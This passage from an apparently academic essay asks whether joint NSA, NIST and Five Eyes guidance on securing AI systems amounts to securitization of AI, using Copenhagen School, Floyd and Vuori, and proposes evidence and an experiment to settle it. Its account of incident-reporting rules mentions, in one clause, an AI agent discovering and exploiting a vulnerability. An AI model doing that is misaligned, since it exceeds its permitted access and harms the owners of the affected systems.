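All these theories may seem far-fetched to an IT manager installing the recommended access controls. Emergency politics usually involves secrecy, compulsion or both, whereas these documents are public, anyone may share them, and nobody has to follow them.

The measures are also ordinary, and adopting them does not make AI a matter of national survival, any more than encrypting customers' records makes banking one. "Deploying AI Systems Securely", published in April 2024, says that the usual requirements for IT "apply to AI systems, too", and most of its advice would suit a payroll database. ExecutiveGov reports that in October 2026 NIST and its partners based their practices on an existing guide to incident response.

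The guidance aims to help organisations use AI, and governments do not normally publish instructions for installing a technology they regard as a threat to the nation's existence. The center's original "end goal" included adoption, in June 2026 the agency heads told defenders to use more AI, and NIST hoped the October practices would strengthen public confidence.

The Copenhagen School warned against being misled by the word "security" and excluded "social security" and "investment securities" because they share only a name with national security. Computer security is closer to national security, but Hansen and Nissenbaum accept that in most cases it does not qualify as a security issue by itself either.

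In June 2026, the US government took the unusual steps of putting export controls on an Anthropic model and ordering a classified process for testing the most capable systems. Neither step required the joint guidance. Someone looking for the securitization of AI could therefore study presidential orders and trade controls rather than the information sheets, which are meant for system administrators.

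This argument is convincing against the 1998 version of the theory but less so against those who have changed the test. Rita Floyd requires neither an audience's approval nor an existential threat. Her test is whether the speaker acts and justifies the action by the threat they declared. New Zealand's cyber centre (NCSC NZ) may meet this test, because its *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI* uses the risks of frontier AI to justify the centre's own programme of work on frontier models.

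By that standard, securitization may have occurred even though no rules were broken. But the standard is low. A city that issues a flood warning and then buys pumps has also acted on a threat it declared. More cases meet Floyd's test than the 1998 test, but meeting it is weaker evidence that democracy has suffered.

The advice is voluntary, but that is only a partial defence because lawmakers and customers can make the same measures compulsory. The point about adoption is weaker still, because if the armed forces come to depend on AI, its theft or failure becomes a national security problem. More adoption can therefore lead to more securitization. The September 2026 advisory already treats the copying of commercial models as a matter for intelligence and police agencies.

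It is also uncertain whether ordinary methods are enough. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes NIST's warning that traditional incident response "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Still, a problem can require new engineering methods without becoming politically exceptional, as happened when companies moved their data to the cloud.

The best reply is that a technically ordinary document can still draw a company closer to an intelligence agency. The October 2026 practices ask companies to report incidents to the NSA as well as to NIST, including cases in which an agent discovers and exploits a vulnerability (NSA, 2026). Because the NSA also hacks foreign networks, these reports raise a concern that reports to NIST alone would not.

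### Evidence that could separate the readings

More quotations from the documents will probably not settle the question. E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* argues that scholars have never agreed on a coherent method, despite many case studies. Showing that attacks on AI are real is not enough either, because securitisation theory concerns how people come to manage a problem as a security problem, whether the danger is real or imaginary.

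In *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, Vuori (2025) describes scholars as still divided, after 35 years of debate, between a "philosophical" and a "sociological" reading of securitization theory. The article is not about AI, but this division helps explain why people can read the same guidance so differently. Someone interested in what a declaration does by its form will study the June 2026 statement, while someone interested in social context will want to know what happened in offices and ministries afterwards.

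The table gives some findings that would favour one reading over another.

| Where to look | If this is ordinary computer security | If the advice securitizes AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions inside companies | Security staff set access rules and leave other AI decisions to others | Security staff gain a veto over which AI projects go ahead |
| Government justifications | Officials cite the guidance only for technical measures | Officials cite it to justify secrecy, surveillance or trade limits |
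| Debate about harms | Companies discuss fairness as much as before | Companies treat a security check as the answer to questions of fairness |
| After an alarm passes | Companies drop measures they no longer need | Extra monitoring stays and finds new uses |

The April 2024 document refers readers to the NSA's ten strategies for securing cloud services. Researchers could easily compare the NSA's cloud and AI publications over several years, counting how often each names an enemy, addresses executives or mentions national survival. If the two sets are similar, the agency probably treats AI as one more kind of software, while a growing difference would suggest that it has come to treat AI as a special case.

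An experiment could test whether it matters whose name is on the advice. Researchers could give managers the same ten measures, attributed at random to the NSA, NIST or a trade association, and ask whether they would let security staff read employees' conversations with a chatbot. If 20% agreed in the NIST group and 30% in the NSA group, about 290 managers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A clear difference would support the view that an intelligence agency's name changes what people accept, even on a routine checklist. If there were no difference, managers would apparently be reading the advice as ordinary computer security, though the NSA's authorship might still matter for what the agency learns from companies.
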